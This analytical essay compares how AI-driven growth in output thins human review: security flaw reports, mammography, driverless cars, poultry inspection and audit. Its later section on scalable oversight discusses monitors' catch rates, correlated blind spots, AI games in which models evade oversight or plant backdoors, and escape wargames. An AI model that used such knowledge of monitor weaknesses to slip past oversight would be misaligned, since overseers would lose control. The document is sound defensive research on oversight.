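The share of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited stayed at about 1.4%, according to VulnCheck, but the total number of flaws doubled, so the number exploited also doubled, from roughly 670 to 1,400. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news article about a study by Google's threat researchers, reports 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two thirds in the monthly rate. The two companies clearly define exploitation differently. Both counts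 roughly measure the absolute number of misses, but neither measures how many attacks the extra searching prevented.

### More candidates than reviewers

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, shows where a backlog forms. It uses Claude models to search for flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Outside security firms check the results before Anthropic reports them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produces, before anyone has sorted them.

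By 2 November, Claude had produced 37,966 candidates, and the firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that they had reviewed 5,008 by 26 August, so they reviewed about 20 a day over the following ten weeks. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Claude added 11,813 candidates between 8 September and 2 November, nearly nine for each one the firms reviewed in the longer period from 26 August. At about 20 a day, the firms would need more than four years to review the remaining 31,590, even if Claude stopped searching.

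Total human review therefore rose, but the share of candidates that people had reviewed fell from about 19% to 17%. Anthropic acknowledges in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its bottleneck is human capacity to validate findings.

The backlog also creates a risk, because another model may find a flaw that is still in it. Between September and November, the number of findings that Anthropic marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600. If other defenders can find the same flaws, attackers may be able to as well.

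In October, Anthropic began to offer projects a way around the bottleneck. Those that sign up for its free OSS Scanner receive the model's reports straight away, with no human review by Anthropic or its partners, so maintainers have to check the reports themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed by reports, and offers the service to those that can keep up with verified reports. According to a separate article, Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports had gone to projects that asked for them.

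### What reaches the maintainers

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to an open-source security mailing list, says that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects by 22 May. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects. The average rose only from 5.7 reports per project to 7.5, because the number of projects more than doubled. By VulnCheck's count, the flaws Anthropic found made up only about 0.5% of the year's total.

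VulnCheck and Anthropic give different counts of fixed flaws. VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 more than in September. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) compares these with 4,866 others that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Anthropic (2026) reports 629 patched flaws on its dashboard. Cornelißen explains that the larger figure includes fixes that maintainers released without replying to Anthropic's report. It is probably the better measure of how many flaws are gone, but it is still only 12% of those reported. Both companies have a reason to prefer their own figures, since VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the model that finds them.

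When only a small share of reports lead to fixes, maintainers may be overloaded, or the reports may not be worth acting on. Both seem partly true of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In May its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that Anthropic's Mythos model had produced five supposedly confirmed findings, and that after hours of checking only one proved to be a flaw, of low severity. According to VulnCheck, curl later received 34 reports from Anthropic. Its developers rejected 19, confirmed 6 as low-severity flaws and had 9 left to assess, so they checked about four reports for each flaw they confirmed. Cornelißen traces these later figures to a LinkedIn post by Stenberg.

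This is far worse than the 94.2% of reviewed candidates that Anthropic's partners confirmed. VulnCheck attributes the curl reports to OSS Scanner. If that is right, no outside firm had filtered them. The 94.2% also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix, so a report that Anthropic counts as valid can be of no use to a maintainer.

Severity ratings should help maintainers choose what to read first. In an analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, whereas maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If nearly every report is rated urgent, the ratings no longer help maintainers choose, much as in Takáts's "crying wolf" model.

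Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, citing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Maintainers normally handle such reports in private so that attackers don't learn of a flaw before users have a fix. Curl gave up that secrecy for less serious flaws because it couldn't add people. Anyone can now help check those reports, which leaves curl's developers more time for the most serious ones.

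Cornelißen's own organisation spends more time on each finding and therefore reports far fewer, and its results suggest that more checking beforehand can help. Its much smaller search found 120 flaws in 15 projects. It reported all of them, each with a reproducible demonstration, and maintainers have fixed 80%. It averaged eight reports per project, about the same as Anthropic's 7.5. The projects and the flaws differ, and Cornelißen has an interest in the comparison, but the number of reports alone doesn't easily explain such a large gap in the share of flaws fixed.

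From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw, and 45 days for other flaws. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the old limits assumed that people would write the fixes and that nobody else would soon find the same flaw. A project that can fix two flaws a week could clear about 26 in 90 days but fewer than nine in 30. Anthropic accepts that the change may put more pressure on maintainers. It promises to supply a patch where possible, to agree on a pace before sending many reports to one project, and to exempt findings that no person has reviewed. Maintainers who receive a patch spend less time writing fixes, but they still have to check that it works and breaks nothing else.

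### Where fixing kept up

Microsoft's patch counts show that the later stages can grow too. A year ago it fixed about 100 flaws a month. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that it fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, compared with 1,261 in all of 2020, its previous record year. Microsoft fixed another 1,093 in November, bringing the year's total to more than 5,100, according to *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs on Security, 2026). Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix the flaws.

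These figures count finished fixes and don't measure the human attention each one received. If Microsoft's staff had tripled the hours they spent on fixes, the average fix in October would still have received about a fifth of the time a fix got a year earlier. Whether that matters depends on how many of the fixes fail or cause new faults, which a count of patches can't measure.

The work then passes to Microsoft's customers, whose security teams often test updates before installing them to make sure they don't disrupt other software. One update can contain many fixes, so testing has probably grown less than fourteenfold, but security experts warn that the large releases are straining these teams. Customers also have less time to test, because each patch helps attackers target those who haven't installed it. Childs (2026) observes in *The November 2026 Security Update Review* that AI is better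 at working backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs than at finding and exploiting flaws in software whose code is secret.

Customers can cope by choosing which fixes to install first. Of the more than 4,000 flaws Microsoft had fixed by October, only 26 had appeared that year in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. It would take a team little work to install those 26 fixes first and deal with the known attacks. But a flaw enters the catalogue only after someone has exploited it, so this approach doesn't protect the first victims.

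Anthropic has also fixed flaws much faster in its own systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a total nearly 30 times the 629 patches in open-source projects. Many of the internal issues may have been minor, so the totals aren't directly comparable. But both Microsoft and Anthropic could fix more flaws because they control the code, can pay people and run AI models to repair it, and suffer if attackers get in. A volunteer maintainer may have to do all the work with no funding, while the finder decides how many reports to send.

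Much like Microsoft, a company that runs agents on its own systems pays for both the monitor and the people who answer its flags, so it can expand the two together if it thinks the protection is worth the cost. But when its agents send code or bug reports to someone else's project, the people who must check the work don't share in the saving, and they can control the volume only by limiting what they accept.

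## Breast screening, driverless cars, poultry inspection and audit

Security centres seldom publish how long people spend on each alert. Four other fields record measures that come closer to human attention per case: how many radiologists read a mammogram, how many remote staff support a fleet of driverless cars, how many birds pass a government inspector each minute, and how much auditing a company pays for.

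### Breast screening

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial of about 106,000 women tested whether software could decide which mammograms need the second reader (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images, which radiologists were to turn on only at the end of their own reading. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

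*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the trial's misses, called interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. The table combines both reports, and its interval cancer counts are calculated from the published rates.

| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
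|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings per woman | 2.07 | 1.15 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Catch rate | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,027 | 1,110 |

In the trial, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms. The trial counted readings, not minutes, but total reading time would still have fallen unless the average reading took about 80% longer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a simulation with British mammograms in which replacing the second reader with AI cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%.

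The improvement looks larger when measured by the catch rate than by the number of missed cancers. The share of known cancers that screening missed fell by a quarter, but the number of interval cancers fell by only 12%, which could be chance. The two figures differ because doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers overall in the AI group, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening. Others might never have caused harm, in which case treating them was needless. Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the AI group had no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which is mildly reassuring. But none of the trial's analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis, as *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out.

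Radiologists in the trial read fewer images, but they also had risk scores and marks to guide them, so the result doesn't show that one unaided radiologist is as good as two. The tenth of examinations with the highest risk scores still had two readers, so the programme removed the second reader only where the software expected few cancers.

Results may also change over time. Nearly all the radiologists in the trial had more than five years' experience of reading without AI. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted AI and 22.4% afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues expect the same loss of skill in people who supervise agents, but the colonoscopy finding comes from one before-and-after comparison. Software can also need adjusting at new sites. Researchers had to recalibrate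 the threshold for flagging mammograms at 12 British sites because the images there differed from the ones they had tested the software on.

The number of women a programme invites depends mainly on age limits, so reducing the reading work per mammogram has little effect on it. A programme that adopted the Swedish procedure would have to screen about 80% more women for its radiologists to do as many readings as before. But breast radiologists are scarce in many countries, according to Hernström and colleagues, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* predicts that workloads will grow because guidelines now recommend screening for more women in their forties and early seventies. Programmes may therefore use the time AI saves to cover vacancies and screen the new age groups, which would keep total reading hours up while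 the time per mammogram fell. This growth isn't simply rebound, because there are medical reasons for the wider age range, though spare capacity makes it easier for a programme to follow the guidelines.

### Driverless cars

A taxi driver watches the road for the whole trip. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has replaced the driver with software and a small remote staff. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The assistants don't watch the cars continuously. They give advice when a car's software requests it, and the software can accept or reject that advice.

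Waymo's cars drove over four million miles a week. Seventy assistants on duty at all times work a total of 11,760 hours a week, or at most 11 seconds per mile, including time spent waiting for questions. A driver who averages 20 miles an hour spends 180 seconds on each mile, so human attention per mile has fallen by at least 94%.

Chinese regulators long required far more remote staff per car than Waymo has, about one operator for every three vehicles, but have since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. The same commentary takes Waymo's ratio as proof that its cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. This is right when measured by time, because 70 people helping one car each can attend to only 2.3% of the fleet at any moment. The ratio is much weaker evidence of how often the cars need help.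 If an average answer took 30 seconds (an invented figure), 70 assistants could in principle answer 1.4 million questions a week, or one for every three miles the fleet drives.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven driverless-car companies the senator questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Older figures for Waymo conflict. A letter from Markey's office to the companies cites a former Waymo operator who reportedly intervened about 30 times a day, while Waymo reported 21 disengagements of its driving system in over 600,000 miles in 2020. The two figures may count different events, but nobody outside the company can check.

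Fewer interventions per mile would justify fewer assistants on workload grounds, since by the fan-out formula one person can cover more cars if each runs longer between requests for help. Safety is harder to judge because a car that misreads a situation with high confidence doesn't request help. A fall in interventions could mean that the cars drive better, or that they fail to detect when they are in difficulty. To tell which, a regulator would need intervention rates alongside crashes and traffic violations per mile, including those in which the car never requested help. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, similarly argues that the safety of the car and the remote assistant should be judged together.

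Remote assistants also make mistakes. Federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after an assistant gave the car wrong information. Every company had assured Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. More assistants per car would not necessarily have prevented this error, though better-informed ones might have.

No federal standards cover remote assistance in the United States, and Markey has called for them. At several companies, a car usually pulls over if it can't reach an assistant in time. As with mandatory review, a staff shortage then delays passengers rather than leaving cars to continue without help. But this safeguard works only when a car detects that it needs help, and a company can still add vehicles as long as few of them get stuck.

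### Poultry inspection

US law requires a government inspector to examine every bird carcass in a federally inspected poultry plant. Inspectors from the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, traditionally stood along the line where workers remove the birds' organs. They picked out unacceptable carcasses and told plant employees which defects to trim.

FSIS's *Modernization of Poultry Slaughter Inspection* (2014) created an optional system in which plant employees remove bad carcasses and trim the rest before a single government inspector looks at every remaining bird at the end of the line. The system moved the sorting from government inspectors to plant employees, not to machines. These employees may spend as much time on each bird as the inspectors did, but their employer earns more when the line runs faster.

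The effect on government attention is easy to calculate from the speeds in FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026).

| System for young chickens | Birds per minute for each inspector on the line | Inspector's time per bird |
|---|---|---|
| Older system, four inspectors | 35 | 1.7 seconds |
| New system, current limit | 140 | 0.43 seconds |
| New system, limit proposed in February 2026 | 175 | 0.34 seconds |

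Coverage is 100% in every row because an inspector sees each bird that reaches the end of the line. Government inspection time per bird falls by three quarters under the new system and would fall by another fifth under the proposal. If a plant ran the same hours at 175 birds a minute, it would process 25% more chickens with the same total inspection time.

FSIS raised line speed limits in steps. In a pilot that began in 1997, 20 chicken plants ran at up to 175 birds a minute. FSIS first proposed that limit for all plants, but after public comments it set the limit at 140 in 2014 because it wanted to see whether other plants could control contamination. The pilot plants kept their higher limit. From 2018, FSIS gave more plants waivers to exceed 140 if they met conditions on Salmonella and compliance, and by 2024 plants with waivers produced a third of the country's young chickens.

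The main evidence on contamination is Cox (2021), which FSIS relies on for the new proposal. The study used records from 97 plants between July 2018 and July 2019. Plants with waivers had no significant increase in Salmonella on carcasses or in food safety violations compared with slower plants.

This supports the agency's case, but less strongly than it first appears. Plants could get a waiver only if they already had low Salmonella rates and a clean recent record, so they might do better than average at any speed. Several ran at 140 to 160 birds a minute, well below the proposed limit. Inspectors also write the violation records, and an inspector with less time per bird may find fewer violations. The Salmonella tests avoid this problem because a laboratory does them, but they measure how cleanly the plant works and are little evidence of what the inspector catches, because nobody can see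 Salmonella on a carcass. Every plant in the study used the new system, so the study can't show whether moving the sorting to plant employees made chicken more or less safe.

The Safe Food Coalition, an alliance of consumer groups, opposes the higher limits in *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026). FSIS responds to such concerns by pointing to its continuing checks. Plants with waivers must test for Salmonella at least weekly, and if more than 9.8% of a plant's samples over a year are positive, FSIS verifies that the plant has found and corrected the cause. Inspectors can also order a plant to slow its line.

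A speed limit is a form of mandatory review, since it ties the number of birds to the time an inspector has. It protects that time only until the regulator raises the limit, and FSIS has a reason to raise it. In its middle estimate, 58 plants would speed up, with yearly benefits of $386 million against costs of $202 million. An organisation that caps its reviewers' workload will face the same kind of calculation whenever the cap limits production.

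### Financial audit

Auditors check whether a company's accounts are reliable. AI lets them scan every transaction for unusual ones, so machines check more of the accounts. People disagree about whether audit firms then employ fewer staff.

Fedyk and colleagues (2022) studied the 36 largest American audit firms from 2010 to 2019, using employees' résumés to measure how many AI specialists each firm had. A typical increase in the share of AI staff (one standard deviation over three years) was associated with a 5.0% lower likelihood that a client later had to restate (correct) its accounts. After three years, audit fees were 2.1% lower and firms had 3.6% fewer accounting employees. The reduction in accounting employees reached 7.1% after four years and was concentrated among juniors.

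Law and Shen (2024), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, reached the opposite conclusion about jobs. They compared 648 local offices and found that those that had hired AI staff had 4.3% more auditors than those that had not yet done so, mostly at junior and middle levels. They found no fall in fees. When they repeated the earlier analysis, the job losses seemed to appear only if it controlled for both a firm's size and whether it was one of the four largest. These measures are closely correlated, so including both may have made the result look more statistically significant than it was.

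The studies may disagree partly because they use different units of comparison, since a firm can expand some offices while it shrinks overall. Audit firms also tend to buy AI centrally, so offices without AI specialists may use the same tools, and an office that hires specialists may be growing for other reasons. Law and Shen tried to account for those other reasons by using differences in the local supply of AI talent. Both studies found that audits improved, which suggests that any thinning of human attention did not cancel the benefit of the tools. Neither measured the hours auditors spent on each client.

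Ashraf (2024), in *Does automation improve financial reporting?*, studied companies that automated their own accounting. After automation, the odds of a material weakness, a serious flaw in the controls that keep accounts accurate, were 62% lower. He also tracked monitoring by outside auditors, measured by their fees, and by the board's audit committee, measured by how often it met.

| Change associated with automation | First year | Eleventh year |
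|---|---|---|
| Audit fees | 5% higher | 16% lower |
| Audit committee meetings | 7% more | 18% fewer |
| Share price reaction to a material weakness | No clear difference | 19 percentage points worse |

The percentages come from Ashraf's regression, which assumes the effects change at a steady rate, so the eleventh-year figures are rough. The pattern is still the most direct evidence of thinning in any of these trades. Monitors watched closely while the automation was new and less closely as it proved reliable, and investors saw the failures that still occurred as more serious.

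Automation could still have reduced total harm. If 5% of companies had a material weakness each year before automation (an invented rate), about 2% would have one afterwards. The average failure would then have to be two and a half times as damaging as before to cancel the reduction. Investors may also react more strongly because a failure at a company with a good record surprises them. Fees may be lower because well-kept accounts take less work to audit, even when auditors are just as careful.

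*Client AI Adoption and Auditing* finds that audit fees fall when companies use AI in their internal processes, but that auditors increase their scrutiny when companies put AI into their products, which makes the accounts more complex and risky. Across all kinds of AI use, fees show no systematic change. This fits with auditors moving some of their attention from routine work to new risks.

### Why the results differ

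The four trades differ in what limits the number of cases and in how soon errors become known.

| Trade | Human attention per case | What limits volume | How errors come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Down 44%, in readings | Age limits for screening | Interval cancers, within about two years |
| Driverless cars | Down at least 94% per mile | Demand for rides and the cost of the fleet | Crashes and violations |
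| Poultry inspection | Down 75% for government inspectors, unknown in total | Demand for chicken and line speed limits | Laboratory tests and inspectors' records |
| Financial audit | Disputed at audit firms, probably down at automated companies | Legal duty of public companies to have an audit | Restatements and control failures, sometimes years later |

Thinning has the best record in breast screening. Researchers compared the new procedure with the old one before recommending it for wider use, and they could count missed cancers using a cancer register. The number of women screened did not depend on the cost of reading mammograms. An interim check on the first 80,033 women had found that detection was not falling. Four trades are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, and breast screening also had the most rigorous study, which makes its success easier to see.

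The experience of Ashraf's companies suggests that a good record before monitoring is cut isn't enough. Their auditors and committees also reduced monitoring after years of good results, but those results came from a period of closer monitoring and showed mainly that failures were rare. They were little guide to how serious a failure might become with less monitoring. FSIS keeps testing for Salmonella after it grants a waiver, so it can respond if a faster plant's results get worse. A screening programme that adopts AI would likewise have to keep counting interval cancers.

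If a screening programme doubled the number of women it screened at the Swedish trial's AI-supported rates, interval cancers would rise from 82 to about 164. But the additional women would have had their cancers anyway, and screening could only help to find them. By contrast, each additional chicken on the line, mile driven or action by an AI agent brings a new chance of harm, so it matters whether volume stays fixed.

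## What this means for claims about scalable oversight

The mammography trial compared two ways of reading a fixed number of images. Most research on scalable oversight has a similar design: it takes a set of answers and tests whether AI help lets a weaker judge assess them better. People often draw three separate claims from this research:

- AI help lets people judge work that they otherwise couldn't (the judgement claim).
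- AI help lowers the cost of a given quality of review (the cost claim).
- AI help keeps people in effective control as deployments multiply (the control claim).

The judgement and cost claims are about a single piece of work, while the control claim is about everything the agents do. Suppose a tool lets reviewers check a code change in five minutes instead of ten, with no loss of quality. The cost claim is then true. But if the company responds by running enough agents to triple the number of changes, the same reviewers can read only two thirds of them, and the rest are merged unread.

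Some good evidence supports the judgement and cost claims. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check whether a court should rule against a defendant who never responded. People with the assistant were more accurate and efficient, and although they sometimes relied on it too much, they still caught most of its mistakes. The results of *Confirmation bias* are less encouraging. In two human studies, its oversight methods did no better overall than letting people consult the AI model. As of mid-2025, the researchers knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which such a method had beaten simple consultation.

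### What the method papers hold fixed

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether a weak judge can label a stronger model's answer more accurately after reading a critic's argument about it. Developers can use such labels as rewards in training. The title says that debate helps, which supports the judgement claim, but this result concerns the quality of each label, not how many answers need one.

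*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the control claim. The researchers had AI models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. In one, the Guard inspects a program for a hidden fault. In another, it tries to stop an AI from escaping in a role-played wargame. The researchers rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point advantage means winning about ten games in eleven.

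They then modelled a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step must succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Three steps at 90% each would give 73%. For a 400-point gap in general ability, the best chains had these estimated success rates:

| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
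| Mafia (finding a hidden killer) | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The Debate result is barely better than the 50% accuracy a judge would get by picking a side at random. These results are extrapolations from simple games, so they don't predict how often a real monitor will fail.

Each rate also covers only one instance of oversight. In their conclusion, Engels and colleagues give a formula for repeated instances. If each instance fails with probability *p*, and any failure means permanent loss of control, the chance of keeping control through *n* instances is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, that chance falls to a half after 69 instances, which takes nearly six years at one instance a month but only 16 months at one a week. For weekly oversight to take nearly six years to reach the same chance, *p* would have to fall to about 0.23%. The formula is the right one for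 the control claim, but the paper leaves the frequency of oversight for future work.

### The test for the control claim

The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that get through, or 1 minus the catch rate. If the harmful share of actions stays the same, the miss rate must fall at least as fast as the number of actions grows, or absolute misses rise. Here is what that requires of a monitor that starts with the 89% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment:

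| Growth in actions | Highest miss rate allowed | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 89% |
| 2 times | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| 10 times | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| 100 times | 0.11% | 99.89% |

The catch rate of 97.7% in the earlier rebound example comes from the same calculation.

A method that halves the miss rate therefore offsets one doubling of the fleet, but a fleet can double again quickly. Commits per engineer at Anthropic grew 5.1-fold in less than a year, more than two doublings. Shlegeris's argument about the budget per action also implies that an organisation can use a better method to increase volume, in which case the miss rate may not fall at all.

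The full test has two more terms, because agents' behaviour and responsibilities change:

expected harm = number of actions × share that are harmful × miss rate × average damage per miss.

If the number of actions grows tenfold, the share that are harmful halves and the average damage per harmful action doubles, the miss rate must still fall to a tenth of its old level to keep total damage from missed actions constant.

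### Why the miss rate may fall too slowly

A monitor can't catch a mistake that it would also make. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. Nine AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% correct, against 41% for the smaller model).

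Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If this is still true of newer models, a company that upgrades both its agents and its monitor may gain less than the monitor's own test scores suggest.

*Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) shows how much shared blind spots can weaken a second check. Two AI agents sorted the same 82,332 cases, and each was wrong on just under 20% of them. Both were wrong on 13.4% of cases, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors had been independent. When the first agent was wrong, the second was also wrong 69% of the time. A company that added the second agent as a check would therefore catch fewer than one in three of the first agent's errors, rather than the four in five it might expect. Escalating only the cases where the agents disagree wouldn't solve this, because the two agreed in about 91% of the cases where the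 system dangerously underestimated the risk.

Human reviewers seem to add more variety than AI reviewers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of scientific papers and found 21.0% overlap between pairs of AI reviewers, against 3.1% between pairs of humans. This suggests that a person may add more than another AI reviewer would, even though the AI reviewers' correct points were more often significant than those of the top-rated human.

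*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that AI agents used as monitors are exposed to the same risks as the agents they watch. An attacker's hidden instructions, for example, might mislead both.

Meanwhile, reviewers may get worse at reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues describe developers who assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. They also warn that if a developer trains agents on users' approvals, careless approvals could teach the agents that bad actions are acceptable. This would raise the share of actions that are harmful, as well as the miss rate.

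Finally, the average miss may do more damage even while agents make fewer mistakes, because companies tend to give more important work to agents that have done well.

### What could offset growth

If better agents cut the harmful share of actions to a tenth of its current level, a company can run ten times as many actions with the same monitor without missing more harmful ones. The agents' remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, though, as OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests.

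Greater model capability may also help the overseer more than the model being overseen. In the Debate and Wargames experiments of Engels and colleagues, Guards improved with capability much more than Houdinis did. In Backdoor Code the Houdinis gained more, mainly because they wrote more working backdoors rather than because they hid them better. This suggests developers should look for forms of oversight in which extra capability helps the monitor more than the agent.

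Organisations can also direct human attention better. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue for checkpoints before actions that are consequential or hard to reverse, because review after a payment or message has been sent is too late. In Anthropic's analysis, about 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents appeared irreversible. If the same share applied to the two-hundred-agent team in the opening example, spending its ten hours of daily review only on irreversible actions would allow 75 seconds for each, compared with 0.6 seconds if the team reviewed every action.

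This depends on the monitor recognising which actions matter, and several reversible steps can add up to irreversible harm. Few developers explain publicly how they handle this. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers and other public documents about agents, chosen for their detail. Records of what agents did were clearly visible in 37 of them, but only 6 made clear where checkpoints were placed, and only 4 made clear how independent the validator of the agent's work was. Some developers may have controls that they don't describe.

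Monitors also don't get tired, so the ten-thousandth action of the day gets the same check as the first. This is an advantage over human reviewers, but it only keeps the miss rate constant as volume grows, and the test requires that rate to fall.

### When more misses are acceptable

One can object that the total number of misses is the wrong measure. If a company's agents earn $1 per action and misses cost an average of 10 cents per action, then ten times as many actions bring ten times the benefit and ten times the damage. Most people would call that an improvement. Some of the new actions may also replace human work that had its own mistakes, so total harm could fall.

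Safety rules for other technologies often follow this reasoning. Engels and colleagues cite American limits of one fatality per 100,000 hours for aircraft and one case of core damage per 10,000 years for a nuclear reactor. Neither limit caps the national total, so a hundred reactors that just met the standard would average one case of core damage every hundred years.

For ordinary, recoverable mistakes, I think the objection is right in substance: misses per unit of benefit are the better measure.

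It is much weaker for rare catastrophes. Suppose each action carries a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of a disaster. Over a year, the ten agents in the opening example would have about a 1% chance of causing one, and the two hundred agents about 20%. If the disaster destroyed the company, or killed people who never shared in the benefits, the extra output wouldn't make up for it. An organisation therefore needs a limit on the total probability of catastrophe, even if it judges everyday errors by their rate.

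### Ways to keep the saving in oversight

An organisation can commit in advance to spending some of the saving on oversight. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the cost of effective oversight can undermine the main reason for using agents, which is that they work on their own.

A team could commit to **a fixed number of review minutes per thousand actions**. The team in the opening example went from 200 minutes to 10. If it had committed to 50, its 60,000 daily actions would need 50 hours of review, five times what its staff provide. With its current staff, it could run only 40 agents. At $60 an hour, the rule would cost 5 cents per action. The rule doesn't ensure careful review, because reviewers can spend the minutes on easy cases. An agent that packs ten commands into one script may also reduce the count of actions, and so the required review, without reducing the risk.

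**A cap on agents per supervisor** is easier to enforce, but it requires either adding supervisors or leaving agents idle. Agents also differ greatly in how much they do, and one agent can launch others. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that the mismatch in speed between people and agents already strains accountability when one person oversees one agent, so even a very low cap may not be enough. Regulators also relax caps under commercial pressure, as China did with remote staff for driverless cars.

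In **random human audits**, people read a random sample of actions, including those the monitor passed. Audits work well for common errors but poorly for rare ones. In the opening example, about one action in 9,000 was harmful and got past the monitor. To have a 95% chance of sampling at least one of these, the team would have to audit about 27,000 actions. At a minute each, that would take all of the team's review time for 45 days, and the auditor would still have to recognise the harm.

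Planted test cases avoid the problem that harmful cases are rare, because every planted case is harmful. If reviewers and monitor together catch all of 53 representative cases, the organisation can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5.5%, which is low enough for the fleet to double. Tenfold growth would require 271 cases without a miss, and hundredfold growth about 2,700. Someone has to write realistic cases and make sure they do no damage if they get through.

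Planted cases mislead if reviewers recognise them or if real failures look different. A system's other faults can also mask the planted cases. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) compared clean runs of a document-processing system with runs that contained planted errors, 220 in all. One component applied the same wrong template to every document, so the monitor's warnings looked the same with and without the planted errors.

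**Expansion only after a measured catch rate.** An organisation could let its fleet grow only by the factor by which its measured miss rate has fallen. Of the five rules, only this one directly applies the test for the control claim. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes a profile that could support this rule, covering how reliable a particular combination of people and agents is, how much oversight it needs and what it costs to run. Testing the combination matters because, in a meta-analysis of 106 studies that the paper cites, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

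Following the rule causes delay, which a company with fast-moving rivals may not accept. The rule also fails if the measured rate doesn't last. Reviewers who catch 99% of planted cases at today's workload may catch far fewer at ten times the workload, and a new model may make different mistakes. The organisation would need to test at the planned volume and repeat the test after each major change.

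### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal requirements for human oversight. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which means AI for listed uses such as recruitment or AI in certain regulated products. Many ordinary coding agents would probably not count as high-risk.

*Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, override its output and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

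Organisations that use the systems have duties too. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article's next paragraph, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 26*, leaves them free to organise their own resources for the task.

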